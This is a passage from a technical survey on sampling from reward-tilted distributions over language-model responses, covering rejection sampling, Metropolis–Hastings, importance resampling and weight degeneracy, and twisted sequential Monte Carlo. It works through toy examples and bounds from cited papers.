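Eikema and colleagues introduce quasi-rejection sampling, which allows this shortfall deliberately and measures it. Let P(y) be the unnormalized target and c a cap that the user chooses. (The paper calls the cap β, which is unrelated to the temperature.) The sampler accepts y with probability min(1, P(y)/(c q(y))). By the same argument as before, the accepted draws follow the distribution proportional to min(P(y), c q(y)), which is the target with any ratio P(y)/q(y) above c reduced to c. Eikema and colleagues prove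 that the total variation distance between this distribution and p* is at most the target probability of the responses whose ratio exceeds c.

In the toy case, P(y)/p0(y) is exp(r(y)), which runs from 1 for A to 54.6 for D. Different caps give:

| Cap c | Average draws | Probability of D | Total variation distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 | 1.6 | 0.016 | 0.300 |
| 7.39 | 3.4 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
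| 20 | 8.8 | 0.088 | 0.120 |
| 40 | 16.1 | 0.161 | 0.047 |
| 54.6 | 20.8 | 0.208 | 0 |

In one experiment, Eikema and colleagues set a target in which every biography was of a scientist and half were of women. Using a fine-tuned model as the proposal, they estimated that the sampler's distance from the target was 0.29 when it accepted one draw in ten and 0.02 when it accepted one in a thousand.

These estimates come from reweighting draws from the proposal, so they can miss responses that the proposal rarely produces. Fifty draws from the toy base model contain no D about 60% of the time. With a cap of 7.39, the estimated distance would then be zero, although the true distance is 0.174. Eikema and colleagues used a million draws per estimate, which makes this error less likely but cannot exclude it for responses rarer than one in a million.

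Block and Polyanskiy ask how many draws are enough when one knows only a divergence between target and proposal. Their sampler discards every response whose ratio of target probability to proposal probability exceeds a threshold t, and applies von Neumann's method to the rest. If KL(target || proposal) is K, the target puts at most about K/log t of its probability on the discarded responses. Keeping this bound below an error ε requires a t of about exp(K/ε), and the number of draws grows with t. They also prove that, for the worst pairs of distributions, no way of choosing among the draws does substantially better.

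Flamich and Wells improve the constants by capping large ratios instead of discarding those responses. For an error of 0.1 in the toy case, the original bound requires about five trillion draws and the improved one about 7,000, while quasi-rejection sampling reaches that error with about 11 draws on average. The bounds are so loose because they must hold for every pair of distributions with the same divergence, including pairs in which a little target probability sits on extremely rare responses. They are of little use for choosing the number of draws for a particular prompt, but they show that a modest KL divergence does not by itself guarantee accurate sampling with few draws.

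### Learned acceptance thresholds

A sampler that rejects only complete responses wastes computation finishing ones that went wrong early. It can instead accept or reject each step of generation, using an estimate of the partial response's future value (the log of the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible endings). If these values are exact, stepwise rejection also samples p* exactly. However, a single upper bound for every step is usually far too high for most steps, so the sampler rejects nearly every candidate.

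*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single bound with a learned baseline, which predicts from the current partial response how high the next step's value is likely to be. The sampler accepts a step with probability min(1, exp(value − baseline)). Training sets the baseline so that values exceed it with probability at most δ, a number the user picks. A smaller δ makes the result more accurate but requires more draws. The proof bounds the total variation distance from a sampler that uses the same value estimates but performs exact rejection sampling, so the bound does not include errors in those estimates.

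The first test used a mixture of two bell curves and rewarded samples that landed in a region with about 0.1% of the base probability. The learned baselines closely matched exact stepwise rejection while using 5.5 times the computation of one ordinary sample, compared with 69 times for the exact version. Both still differed visibly from p* because the value estimates were imperfect.

The second test used LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked words over many steps, and asked for a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C:

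| Method | Temperature | Average reward | Computation relative to one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | – | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Exact stepwise rejection | 0.3 | 0.863 | 1.98 |
| Learned baselines | 0.3 | 0.885 | 1.21 |
| Exact stepwise rejection | 0.1 | 0.923 | 12.60 |
| Learned baselines | 0.1 | 0.917 | 1.59 |
| Best-of-2 | – | 0.893 | 2.00 |

The savings are largest at low temperature, where a fixed bound is most wasteful. But the stories may follow different distributions even if their average rewards are similar, and the computation column excludes the one-time computation needed to train the value estimates and baselines.

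### Metropolis–Hastings

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm needs neither M nor Z. It keeps a current response y, proposes a replacement y′, and either moves to y′ or stays at y. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to accept with probability

min( 1, P(y′) q(y′→y) / (P(y) q(y→y′)) ),

where q(y→y′) is the probability of proposing y′ from y. After a rejection, y counts as a sample once more. If each proposal is a fresh draw from the base model, the base probabilities cancel and the rule becomes min(1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β)), as *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (2026) derives for generators that start from random noise. The chain always accepts a better response and sometimes accepts a worse one.

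To see why this leads to p*, suppose that the current response already follows it. The probability of being at y and then moving to a different response y′ is

p0(y) p0(y′) min( exp(r(y)/β), exp(r(y′)/β) ) / Z.

Swapping y and y′ leaves this expression unchanged, so moves in the two directions balance and the distribution stays at p*. A chain that starts from another distribution approaches p* but generally does not reach it in a finite number of steps.

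Starting from one base draw in the toy case, the chain holds D with probability 0.134 after 20 updates, below the target of 0.208, and its total variation distance from the target is 0.07. Each update multiplies D's remaining shortfall by 1 − 1/M, or 0.952. The largest ratio, M, therefore determines how fast the chain converges, just as it determines how many draws rejection sampling needs, although the user doesn't have to know M to run the chain. *Exact Convergence Analysis of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms* (2020) proves that the rate is the same from every fixed starting point, so a better first response doesn't improve it.

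Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, prove that the output distribution of a Metropolis–Hastings chain is never farther from the target than that of soft best-of-n with the same number of draws, whether measured by total variation or by KL divergence in either direction. They also computed both distributions exactly for continuations of up to four tokens, with a target that combined two fine-tuned models. In one setting, two draws removed 96.8% of the average divergence with Metropolis–Hastings and 76.0% with soft best-of-n. The starting divergence was only 0.0013 nats, so this was an easy case. Kurennoy and colleagues show that the required number of draws can grow exponentially with response length, because no selection rule can return a response that the proposal never produced.

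*Reasoning with Sampling*, a 2025 paper on drawing better answers from base models, raises the same concern about mixing time, the number of steps the chain needs to get close to its target.

 To shorten it, *Reasoning with Sampling* builds a response in stages and starts each stage's chain from the result of the previous one.

Successive samples from a chain are also correlated. Once the toy chain reaches D, it stays there for about 26 steps on average, so a short run may contain no D at all or almost nothing but D. Restarting the chain for every sample removes the correlation, but then each sample requires a full run. Proposing small edits instead of whole new responses can increase the correlation. When Eikema and colleagues changed one token at a time and kept one text from every 1,000 steps, all 1,000 texts in their biography experiment were identical. When they proposed whole new texts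 and used the same spacing, 95% were unique. The identical texts were all about a scientist, as required, so checking only that requirement would have given the stuck chain a perfect score.

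## How many samples does reweighting need, and why do weights degenerate?

The accept-or-reject methods evaluate one draw at a time, whereas reweighting takes a fixed number of draws, keeps them all, and gives each an importance weight. The user therefore knows in advance how much computation this requires, but the result only approximates the target. The approximation is poor when one or a few draws have almost all the weight, a problem called weight degeneracy. The number of draws needed to avoid this can grow exponentially with the KL divergence between target and proposal.

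### From weighted draws to a single response

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) analyzes the standard procedure, self-normalized importance sampling. This procedure takes n draws, divides each draw's importance weight by the total weight, and uses the weighted average of any quantity over the draws to estimate its average under the target.

An assistant has to return a single response rather than a weighted average. Resampling provides one by picking one of the draws at random, with probability equal to its normalized weight. When the base model is the proposal, this is soft best-of-n with weights exp(r(y)/λ) and temperature λ = β. Using a different λ changes the target to the distribution with that temperature. As λ shrinks toward zero, the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as λ grows, it becomes a plain draw from the base model.

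Suppose ten draws from the toy base model at β = 1 give six As, three Bs and one C. The weights add to 21.5, so resampling returns A with probability 0.28, B with 0.38 and C with 0.34. It cannot return D, which has probability 0.21 under the target. If one of the As had been a D, the weights would add to 75.1 and resampling would return D with probability 0.73. No single pool of ten comes close to the target, and the procedure works only because errors partly cancel across pools.

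Responses resampled from the same pool are therefore not independent. With the D in the pool, two picks are both D 53% of the time, compared with 4% for two independent draws from the target. Drawing a fresh pool for each response removes this dependence but requires n new draws every time.

### How close the returned response comes to the target

Let χ² stand for the variance of the weights divided by the square of their mean, which is also the chi-squared divergence of the target from the proposal. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

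KL(target || output) ≤ log(1 + χ²/n),

where the output distribution averages over all possible pools. In the toy case χ² is 4.4, and the probabilities are simple enough to work out:

| Draws n | Probability of D | KL(target \|\| output) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.68 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.42 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.179 | 0.003 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 0.205 | 0.00003 | 0.004 |

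For large n the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the divergence in the table falls faster, dropping about a hundredfold from 100 to 1,000 draws. This contradicts the paper's argument that no rate faster than 1/n is possible in general because the total variation distance cannot fall faster than 1/√n. Sanz-Alonso and Wang review a bound on bias that implies a total variation distance of at most 2(χ²+1)/n, which is incompatible with the claimed 1/√n limit once n is large. Errors of order 1/√n do occur in the weighted frequencies within one pool, but they largely average out across pools.

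The upper bound remains valid, and it shows how strongly the number of samples needed depends on the temperature β. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that the divergence with n samples is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. This bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 nats with three samples at β = 1, but requires about 55,000 at β = 0.1.

### The exponential law

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that importance sampling needs roughly exp(L) draws, where L is KL(target || proposal). L is the average of log R(y) over responses y drawn from the target, where R(y) is the target probability of y divided by its proposal probability. If log R(y) is nearly always close to L for these responses, then a typical one is about exp(L) times less likely under the proposal than under the target. Together, these typical responses have a proposal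 probability of about exp(−L), so it takes about exp(L) draws from the proposal to see one.

With n = exp(L + t) draws and known Z, the expected error in the estimated average of a function f is at most

‖f‖ × ( exp(−t/4) + 2 √Pr(log R > L + t/2) ),

where ‖f‖ is the root-mean-square size of f, and both it and the probability refer to the target. The theorem also has a converse. With n = exp(L − t) draws and self-normalized weights, there is a probability of at least 1 − exp(−t/2) that the pool contains no response with log R above L − t/2. The weighted sample then gives such responses no probability at all, although they may make up nearly all of the target.

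Both halves of the theorem are informative only if log R is concentrated around L. If s is the typical size of its fluctuations, the theorem puts the required number of draws between exp(L − O(s)) and exp(L + O(s)). This threshold is sharp when s is small compared with L, but only on a logarithmic scale. The upper bound is also loose, as Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge. Making exp(−t/4) smaller than 0.1 requires a t of about 9.2, or about ten thousand times exp(L) draws.

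The condition fails in the toy case, where log R has a standard deviation of 1.4 around a mean of 0.68. Although exp(L) is 2.0, two draws contain no D 98% of the time.

Estimating the probability of a rare event under the target can take even more draws. To find how many draws a small relative error requires, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the target with the target conditioned on the event. If the event is D, the relevant divergence is log(1/0.01), so the estimate takes on the order of 100 draws. So even when the overall divergence is small, estimating the probability of rare responses, including harmful ones, can take many draws.

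### Effective sample size and the χ² criterion

Practitioners usually monitor importance sampling with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For n draws, it equals n when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single draw has all the weight. When n is large, it is close to n/(χ²+1), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the target from the sampling distribution.

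In the toy case χ²+1 is 5.4, so a hundred draws have an effective sample size of about 18. The 5.4 is larger than exp(L) because it is the average of the ratio R over target responses, while L is the average of R's logarithm. Response D alone contributes 79% of the average of R.

Sanz-Alonso and Wang prove that, for any function with values between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the weighted average over n draws is at most 4(χ²+1)/n. They also prove that if the variance of R under the target stays below (χ²+1)², a sample much smaller than χ²+1 fails as the target and proposal become more different. Without that condition, χ²+1 can be far larger than the number of draws needed.

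### A target ten nats away

The difference between the criteria is extreme when the weights are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Let τ² be the variance of the log weights under the proposal. Then KL(target || proposal) is τ²/2 and χ²+1 is exp(τ²). A divergence of 10 nats means τ² = 20, which gives:

- an exponential-law threshold of exp(10), or about 22,000 draws;
- a χ²+1 of exp(20), or about 485 million, so the ideal effective fraction is exp(−20), about two in a billion.

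Under the target, log R follows a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 4.5. Half of the average that defines χ²+1 comes from responses with log R above 30, which have a combined target probability of only four in a million. A pool can represent most of the target while missing the responses that determine χ². The theorems don't contradict each other, because Sanz-Alonso and Wang's condition for necessity fails badly here.

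However, 22,000 draws are not enough for a good sample. *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (Block and Shetty, 2026) replaces both criteria with the coverage profile, which gives, for each number M, the target probability of responses whose ratio R is at least M. Sampling within a total variation distance ε of the target takes about M log(1/ε) draws, where M is large enough to reduce that probability to about ε. In the log-normal case, responses with R of at least 22,000 still have half of the target probability. The probability falls to 10% when M is about 7 million and to 1% when M is about 700 million.

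The exponential law therefore marks the scale at which reweighting begins to work. The number of draws needed beyond that depends on the accuracy required and on the tail of the ratio. Block and Shetty also prove that estimating Z is harder than producing a sample. If R never exceeds a fixed bound, the draws needed for sampling grow only as log(1/ε), while estimating Z to a relative error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² draws.

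The KL and variance criteria sometimes agree. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) studied proposals designed to find rare events in systems with a little random noise. As the noise shrank, the two criteria gave the same growth rates for the required sample size.

### A healthy effective sample size can be misleading

The pool of six As, three Bs and one C has an effective sample size of 5.6. Replacing one A with a D lowers it to 1.8, even though the new pool includes a response that the first one lacked. The effective sample size depends only on the weights of responses already drawn, and those weights are more equal when D is missing.

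Chatterjee and Diaconis give a starker example. Suppose the base model has a million equally likely responses, and the target puts half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. A pool of 1,000 draws misses the special response 99.9% of the time. All its weights are then equal, so its effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum, even though the pool lacks the response that holds half the target's probability. exp(L) is also misleading here, because it is only 500, while a pool needs about a million draws to have a good chance of containing the special response. The log ratio takes two very different values, so the concentration condition fails.

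Chatterjee and Diaconis devised this case as a counterexample to their own diagnostic, the expected share of the total weight held by the largest weight. They still recommend the diagnostic because it works in many natural examples. In one such example, each of 100 independent coin tosses comes up heads with probability 0.5 under the proposal and 0.7 under the target. The exponential law gives about 3,700 draws, and χ²+1 is about 2.8 million. In simulations with up to a million draws, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small even when the actual error was large. The largest-weight diagnostic correctly flagged the small samples as inadequate.

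Even a very large sample can underestimate χ². In *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, Sanz-Alonso (2016) compared two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 3.5 apart, which gives log-normal weights and a KL divergence of 6.1 nats. His estimate of χ² from 100 million draws implied a necessary sample size of about 10,000, while the exact formula implies about 170,000. The estimate was too low because the draws that contribute most to χ² were too rare to appear in the sample.

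Sanz-Alonso suggests an alternative effective sample size based on KL divergence, the exponential of the entropy of the normalized weights. A single large weight reduces it less, and it is 3.0 for the toy pool with a D. But it is 7.4 for the pool without one, so it also fails to detect that D is missing. A low effective sample size is good evidence of a problem, but a high one shows only that the samples drawn have similar weights.

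### Response length

For responses built token by token, KL(target || base) is the sum, over all positions, of the average divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. Small differences at each token can therefore add up until reweighting needs an impractical number of samples. If the target differs from the base by 0.02 nats per token, the divergence is 10 nats for a 500-token response and 20 nats for a 1,000-token response. That doubling in length raises the exponential law's threshold from 22,000 draws to 485 million.

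Whether the divergence grows this way depends on the reward. For a yes-or-no constraint, the divergence is −log Z, so a rule that 10% of responses satisfy gives a divergence of 2.3 nats whether the responses are short or long. If the reward is an average of per-token scores, each token has less influence as the response gets longer, and at a fixed β the divergence shrinks roughly as 1/m for m independent tokens. To keep the same improvement at every token, β must fall in proportion to 1/m. The divergence then grows in proportion to m, and the number of draws needed grows exponentially with m.

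The average log ratio can also grow without a matching loss of coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) measured both for models trained on a graph reasoning task, comparing each model with the distribution that produced its training data. At the end of training, KL(data || model) grew linearly with sequence length, but coverage at a fixed threshold did not vary with length. The growth in KL must have come from sequences already beyond the threshold. In such a case, exp(KL) would overstate the difficulty of sampling to moderate accuracy.

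### The collapse theorems

Weather forecasters encountered this problem with particle filters. A particle filter keeps many simulated states of a system, called particles, and weights each by how well it fits a new observation. In a system with many dimensions, one particle may end up with nearly all the weight after a single observation. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, proved that under certain conditions the largest normalized weight converges to one as both the dimension and the number of particles grow.

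Weights degenerate because a log weight is a sum of many contributions, one for each observed dimension. If these are roughly independent, the sum is approximately normal, with a standard deviation τ that grows with the square root of the dimension. The ratio of the largest weight to the second largest is exp(τ × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two highest of n standard normal draws, one per particle. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) notes that the gap is of order 1/√(2 log n), so it shrinks very slowly as particles are added. When τ is much larger than √(2 log n), the largest weight is many times larger than the next one.

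Snyder, in *Particle filters, the “optimal” proposal and high-dimensional systems*, gives the approximation

E[1/largest weight] ≈ 1 + √(2 log n)/τ,

which holds when √(log n) is much smaller than τ. With a divergence of 100 nats, τ is 14.1, and a pool of 1,000 draws gives 1.26, corresponding to a largest weight of roughly 0.8. To keep the largest weight from rising as τ increases, n must grow as exp(τ²/2). In the log-normal case τ²/2 is exactly KL(target || proposal), so the collapse theorems and the exponential law have the same exponent.

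The number of particles needed grows steeply with dimension, even in simple systems. Bengtsson and colleagues set the number of particles to the dimension to the power 2.5, which gives 100,000 particles for 100 dimensions, and the largest weight still moved toward one as the dimension increased. *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008) reports that a 200-dimensional example with independent components needs at least 10¹¹ particles.

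However, dimension is only a proxy for the variance of the log weights. Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008) showed in *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* that the collapse depends on an effective dimension, which sums how much each direction varies relative to the observation noise. If that sum stays bounded, the weights do not collapse, no matter how many dimensions there are. Snyder adds that dependence between components makes collapse less likely, because the system then behaves as though it had fewer components.

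### How far the theorems apply to text

For soft best-of-n, τ is the standard deviation of the reward across the base model's responses to one prompt, divided by β. Response length matters only through its effect on that standard deviation. If rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, then β = 1 gives an exponential-law threshold of 1.6 draws, even for a book-length response. At β = 0.25 the threshold is about 3,000, and at β = 0.1 it is about 5 × 10²¹. The last figure assumes responses with rewards about ten standard deviations above the mean, which a real reward model may never produce. Its scores also need not be sums of many weakly dependent parts, so the normal approximation is least reliable in the tail, which has the most effect on the threshold.

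The theorems fit more closely when one language model supplies the draws and another defines the target. The weight of a response is then the product of the two models' probability ratios for each token. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training with responses from an older version of a model, states that the variance of this product grows exponentially with length. In *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the products were often too large for stable 32-bit arithmetic. The training software capped the log weight at 20, and preliminary experiments frequently hit the cap.

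*TeamTR* (2026) measured how much the effective sample size fell in a team of three Qwen3-8B agents working on competition mathematics. The experiment took responses collected before training and reweighted them to match the team after some of its members had been updated. After one update, the effective sample size was 42% of the number of responses. After two, it was 18%, and the largest weight had risen from 87 to 312.

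Real log weights are not exactly normal. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the measured effective fraction of single-token weights with the log-normal prediction while training the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The two agreed at step 10, but the measured fraction fell below one half at step 11 and the predicted fraction only at step 14. By step 40, 11% of tokens had a ratio below 0.5, compared with a predicted 28%. Most tokens' ratios had hardly changed, but a few had changed a great deal. The log-normal formula can therefore overestimate effective sample size, even over single tokens.

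Once a pool has degenerated, resampling only copies its dominant response. Drawing from a better proposal reduces the variance of the weights, and sequential Monte Carlo spreads the weighting over the course of generation. Snyder's analysis of particle filters suggests a limit to how much a better proposal can help. Even when the proposal takes the newest observation into account, the number of particles needed grows exponentially with the variance of the log weights, although that variance is smaller than with a proposal that ignores the observation.

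## How does sequential Monte Carlo steering work, and what does it fix?

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) grows several partial responses, called particles, in parallel. At regular points it copies the promising ones and drops others, whereas reweighting happens only after responses are complete. If the estimates of which particles are promising are good, the number of particles needed grows polynomially with response length, while reweighting can need exponentially many samples.

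Suppose a response has 200 tokens, the base model makes each one good or bad with equal probability, and each good token doubles exp(r/β). Under the target, each token is then good with probability 2/3, so a typical response has about 133 good tokens. The best of 32 complete draws from the base model has only about 115. KL(target || base) is 11.3 nats, so the exponential law's threshold is about 83,000 draws. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes SMC on responses of this kind. Its formula gives an average of 132.4 good tokens per response for 32 particles with ideal estimates, at a total variation distance of about 0.06 from the target.

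### The algorithm

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, set out the version known as twisted SMC. It relies on a twist function ψ, which gives every partial response a positive number estimating its future value. Write y₁:ₜ for the first t tokens of a response. The sampler starts with N empty particles and repeats three operations:

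1. Propose: extend each particle with a token drawn from a proposal q, which may be the base model.
2. Weight: give each particle the incremental weight

   wₜ = [ p0(yₜ | y₁:ₜ₋₁) / q(yₜ | y₁:ₜ₋₁) ] × ψ(y₁:ₜ) / ψ(y₁:ₜ₋₁).

3. Resample: draw N particles with replacement, with probability proportional to weight, and continue from these.

At the last token, the sampler replaces the twist ψ(y₁:ₜ) with exp(r(y)/β), so the final weights use the true reward. It then returns one particle, chosen with probability proportional to its final weight. A step can also be a block of tokens or a sentence, which reduces calls to the network that computes the twist.

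When the base model is the proposal, the first ratio equals one, and the weight is the factor by which the twist rose or fell. When the weights are multiplied along a whole response, the intermediate twists cancel, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Apart from a constant, the product is p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / q(y), the ordinary importance weight. The twist therefore affects which particles survive without changing the target. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) likewise notes that a better choice of scores for partial sentences reduces the variance of the weights but does not change the target.

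Some particle methods for language models skip the division by the earlier twist. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, weight each partial solution by the exponential of its current score. The scores accumulate over the steps, so the implied target differs from p* and favours responses that scored well throughout.

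### The optimal twist

Sampling p* exactly, one token at a time, requires the target probability of every possible beginning. Summing the target over all endings of y₁:ₜ gives

p*(y₁:ₜ) = p0(y₁:ₜ) ψ*(y₁:ₜ) / Z, where ψ*(y₁:ₜ) = E[ exp(r(y)/β) | y₁:ₜ ].

The expectation is over the ways the base model might finish the response. Dividing the formula for t tokens by the formula for t − 1 tokens gives the target's next-token probabilities:

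p*(yₜ | y₁:ₜ₋₁) = p0(yₜ | y₁:ₜ₋₁) ψ*(y₁:ₜ) / ψ*(y₁:ₜ₋₁).

These add up to one because ψ* of a beginning is the average of ψ* over the base model's next tokens. A sampler with access to ψ* could draw from them directly and produce an exact sample with a single particle, because every incremental weight would equal one. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding zero-variance property for diffusion models, which generate by gradually removing noise or filling in masked tokens.

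To see this in the toy case, suppose that every response has two tokens, that A and D both begin with u, and that B and C both begin with v. With β = 1:

| First token | Possible responses | Base probability | Average reward | ψ* | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | A, D | 0.61 | 0.07 | 1.88 | 0.436 |
| v | B, C | 0.39 | 1.23 | 3.80 | 0.564 |

After u, the target continues to D with probability 0.476. Multiplying this by 0.436 gives 0.208, D's probability under the target.

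Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) note in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that β log ψ* is the soft value function of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. It obeys a soft Bellman equation, in which the value of a beginning is β times the log of the average of exp(value/β) over the next token. This value lies between the average and the highest reward of the possible endings, closer to the average when β is large and closer to the highest when β is small. The beginning u has an average reward of 0.07 but a soft value of 0.63, because one of its endings is D. If a single-particle sampler used exp(average reward) as its twist for the first token and chose the second token exactly, it would return D 15.6% of the time instead of 20.8%.

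Many SMC systems use a process reward model, a network that scores partial solutions, as the twist. For a yes-or-no reward, ψ* is the probability that the base model will finish the response acceptably, so a process reward model that estimated this probability perfectly would be the optimal twist. For a graded reward, predicting the average reward is not enough, as u shows. Because ψ* is as intractable as Z, developers use hand-made scores or learn a twist, and learning a twist is a form of training. A learned twist can also improve the proposal. Zhao and colleagues prove that drawing the next token in proportion to p0 × ψ minimizes the variance of the next incremental weight.

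### Why finitely many particles leave a bias

As the number of particles grows, the output of SMC converges to p* for any positive twist, even a poor one. This property, called consistency, doesn't determine how close the output is to p* with 32 particles. With one particle and the base model as the proposal, resampling has no effect, so the output is an ordinary sample from the base model.

Let Ẑ, the estimate of Z, be the product, over all steps, of the average incremental weight in the pool. The average of Ẑ over many runs is exactly Z, whatever the twist and the number of particles. If each run counted in proportion to its Ẑ, the returned responses would follow p* exactly. The bias arises because a user who takes one response from each run gives all runs equal weight. Golowich and colleagues prove that the total variation distance to the target is at most the average of |Ẑ − Z| divided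 by 2Z. If Ẑ differs from Z by 10% on average, the distance is at most 0.05.

This suggests fixing the problem by applying rejection sampling to whole runs. The sampler keeps a run's output with probability proportional to Ẑ and otherwise starts again. Golowich and colleagues show that if the twist is always within a constant factor of ψ*, the numbers of particles and restarts needed grow only with the log of the inverse error. Without the restarts, their guarantee requires four times as many particles to halve the error.

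### How many particles are enough?

The main theorem of Golowich and colleagues bounds the total variation distance between the output of SMC and the target by

√( H² C_act (C_χ² + 1) / N ).

H is the number of steps and N is the number of particles. C_act, the action-level coverage, is the largest ratio of the target's probability to the base model's for any single next step, given what came before. C_χ² measures errors in the twist, ψ. At each length, the twist implies a distribution over beginnings proportional to p0 × ψ, and C_χ² is an upper bound on the chi-squared divergence of the target's distribution over beginnings from that distribution.

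This divergence equals the product of the averages of ψ/ψ* and ψ*/ψ under the target, minus one, so multiplying the whole twist by a constant doesn't change it. A divergence of 1 allows substantial errors, such as a twist that is nearly six times too high for half of the target's beginnings relative to the other half.

With H = 100, C_act = 2 and C_χ² = 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires four million particles, far more than anyone would run for a single answer. But rejection sampling from the base model could need about 10³⁰ draws on average, because a ratio of 2 at each step allows a ratio of up to 2¹⁰⁰ for the whole response. Doubling the response length quadruples the SMC bound and squares the rejection bound.

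SMC helps most when the target differs from the base model by a little at every step, and helps little when one rare token accounts for most of the difference. In the toy case, D is 20.8 times as likely under the target as under the base model, but once the first token is u, the target is 29 times as likely to continue to D. This is a counterexample to Rohatgi and colleagues' claim that the largest single-step ratio never exceeds the largest whole-response ratio. They are still right that the whole-response ratio can reach 2ᴴ while no single-step ratio exceeds 2, which is the more important observation.

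A few very large errors in the twist can make the chi-squared divergence enormous or infinite. For this case, Golowich and colleagues give a second bound based on coverage. Given a threshold M, the bound includes a term that sums, over all steps, the target probability of beginnings that the twist underrates by a factor of M or more. Rare large errors then add only their probability to the term, but for a fixed M the term does not shrink as particles are added.

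### A perfect twist does not make SMC exact

The main bound grows with H even if the twist is perfect, and part of that growth reflects a real need for more particles. Resampling divides each particle's weight by the total for the pool, so a particle's chance of survival depends on the other particles. In the example with good and bad tokens, a pool of 32 produces good tokens at a rate of 0.662 instead of 0.667. This difference hardly matters over 200 tokens, but over 10,000 it gives a total variation distance of about 0.38 from the target. Golowich and colleagues use this example to prove that SMC with a perfect twist can need at least on the order of √H particles. Their upper bound grows as H², and the exact growth rate is an open problem.

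They also propose SMC with rejection sampling, a variant that avoids this defect. At each step, it picks a surviving particle at random, extends it with a draw from the base model, and accepts the extension with probability ψ(new)/(η ψ(old)), where η is at least the largest factor by which the twist can rise in one step. It repeats this until it has accepted N extensions. Because acceptance does not depend on the rest of the pool, one particle is enough for an exact sample when the twist is perfect. If the chi-squared divergence is at most ε² at every step, the error is at most εH/√N. The method needs about η proposals for every accepted particle, and the user must know a valid η in advance.

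### Small errors in the twist can add up

Single-particle guided sampling draws each token in proportion to p0 × ψ, the base model's probability times the twist, and never revises it. Rohatgi and colleagues show how this can fail, using a base model that generates *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability and a target that forbids *c*. If the twist is 10% too high for prefixes ending in *a* and correct for all others, the sampler picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This small error accumulates, and after 400 tokens the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and the target is about 0.37.

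In the second example, the twist is correct but arrives one token late, so it doesn't help choose the current token, and single-particle sampling reproduces the base model. SMC handles both errors better because its weights divide by the previous twist. A particle that gained weight from an inflated score loses that gain at the next step, and a particle with a badly chosen token loses weight one token later. This works only if resampling has kept an alternative in the pool.

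*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* measures twist quality by the Bellman error. Recall that ψ* of a beginning equals the average of ψ* over the base model's next steps. A twist has Bellman error ε if it always satisfies this equation to within a factor of 1 + ε. Let L be the most that the twist can change in one step. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* proves that SMC reaches a total variation distance of δ with

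N = L⁶ H (1 + ε)^(6(H−1)) / (2δ)

particles. For H = 100, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, this is about 12 million particles when ε = 0.01 and about 10²⁹ when ε = 0.1. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/H, the exponential factor stays bounded and the cost becomes polynomial.

The paper also proves that if ε stays fixed, any sampler with access only to base-model draws and twist values needs exponentially growing computation in the worst case, with a lower bound that grows as (1 + ε)^(2H/3). The exponents in the two results differ by a factor of nine, so the particle figures may be very pessimistic.

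This is compatible with the theorem of Golowich and colleagues, which allows a constant-factor error in the twist at every length, because the two conditions measure different things. Per-step errors of 1 + ε can multiply to (1 + ε)ᴴ over a whole response, and a Bellman error of order 1/H keeps that product bounded. A twist whose errors go up and down can have a large Bellman error but stay within a constant factor of ψ*, in which case the bound of Golowich and colleagues still gives polynomial compute. The exponential lower bound comes from twists whose errors do multiply.

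### Looking ahead and backtracking

SMC decides which particles to keep before it has seen any later scores. Golowich and colleagues call such methods myopic and prove that no fixed number of particles is enough for responses of every length, even if the single-step ratio is at most 2 and the twist is within a factor of about 20 of ψ*. In their construction, the twist shows whether a token was right only after a further block of tokens. If all N particles contain the same token by the end of the block, that token was chosen without any information about whether it was right. Otherwise, each option appears in at most N − 1 particles, and the block contains a smaller version of the same construction, designed to make N − 1 particles fail.

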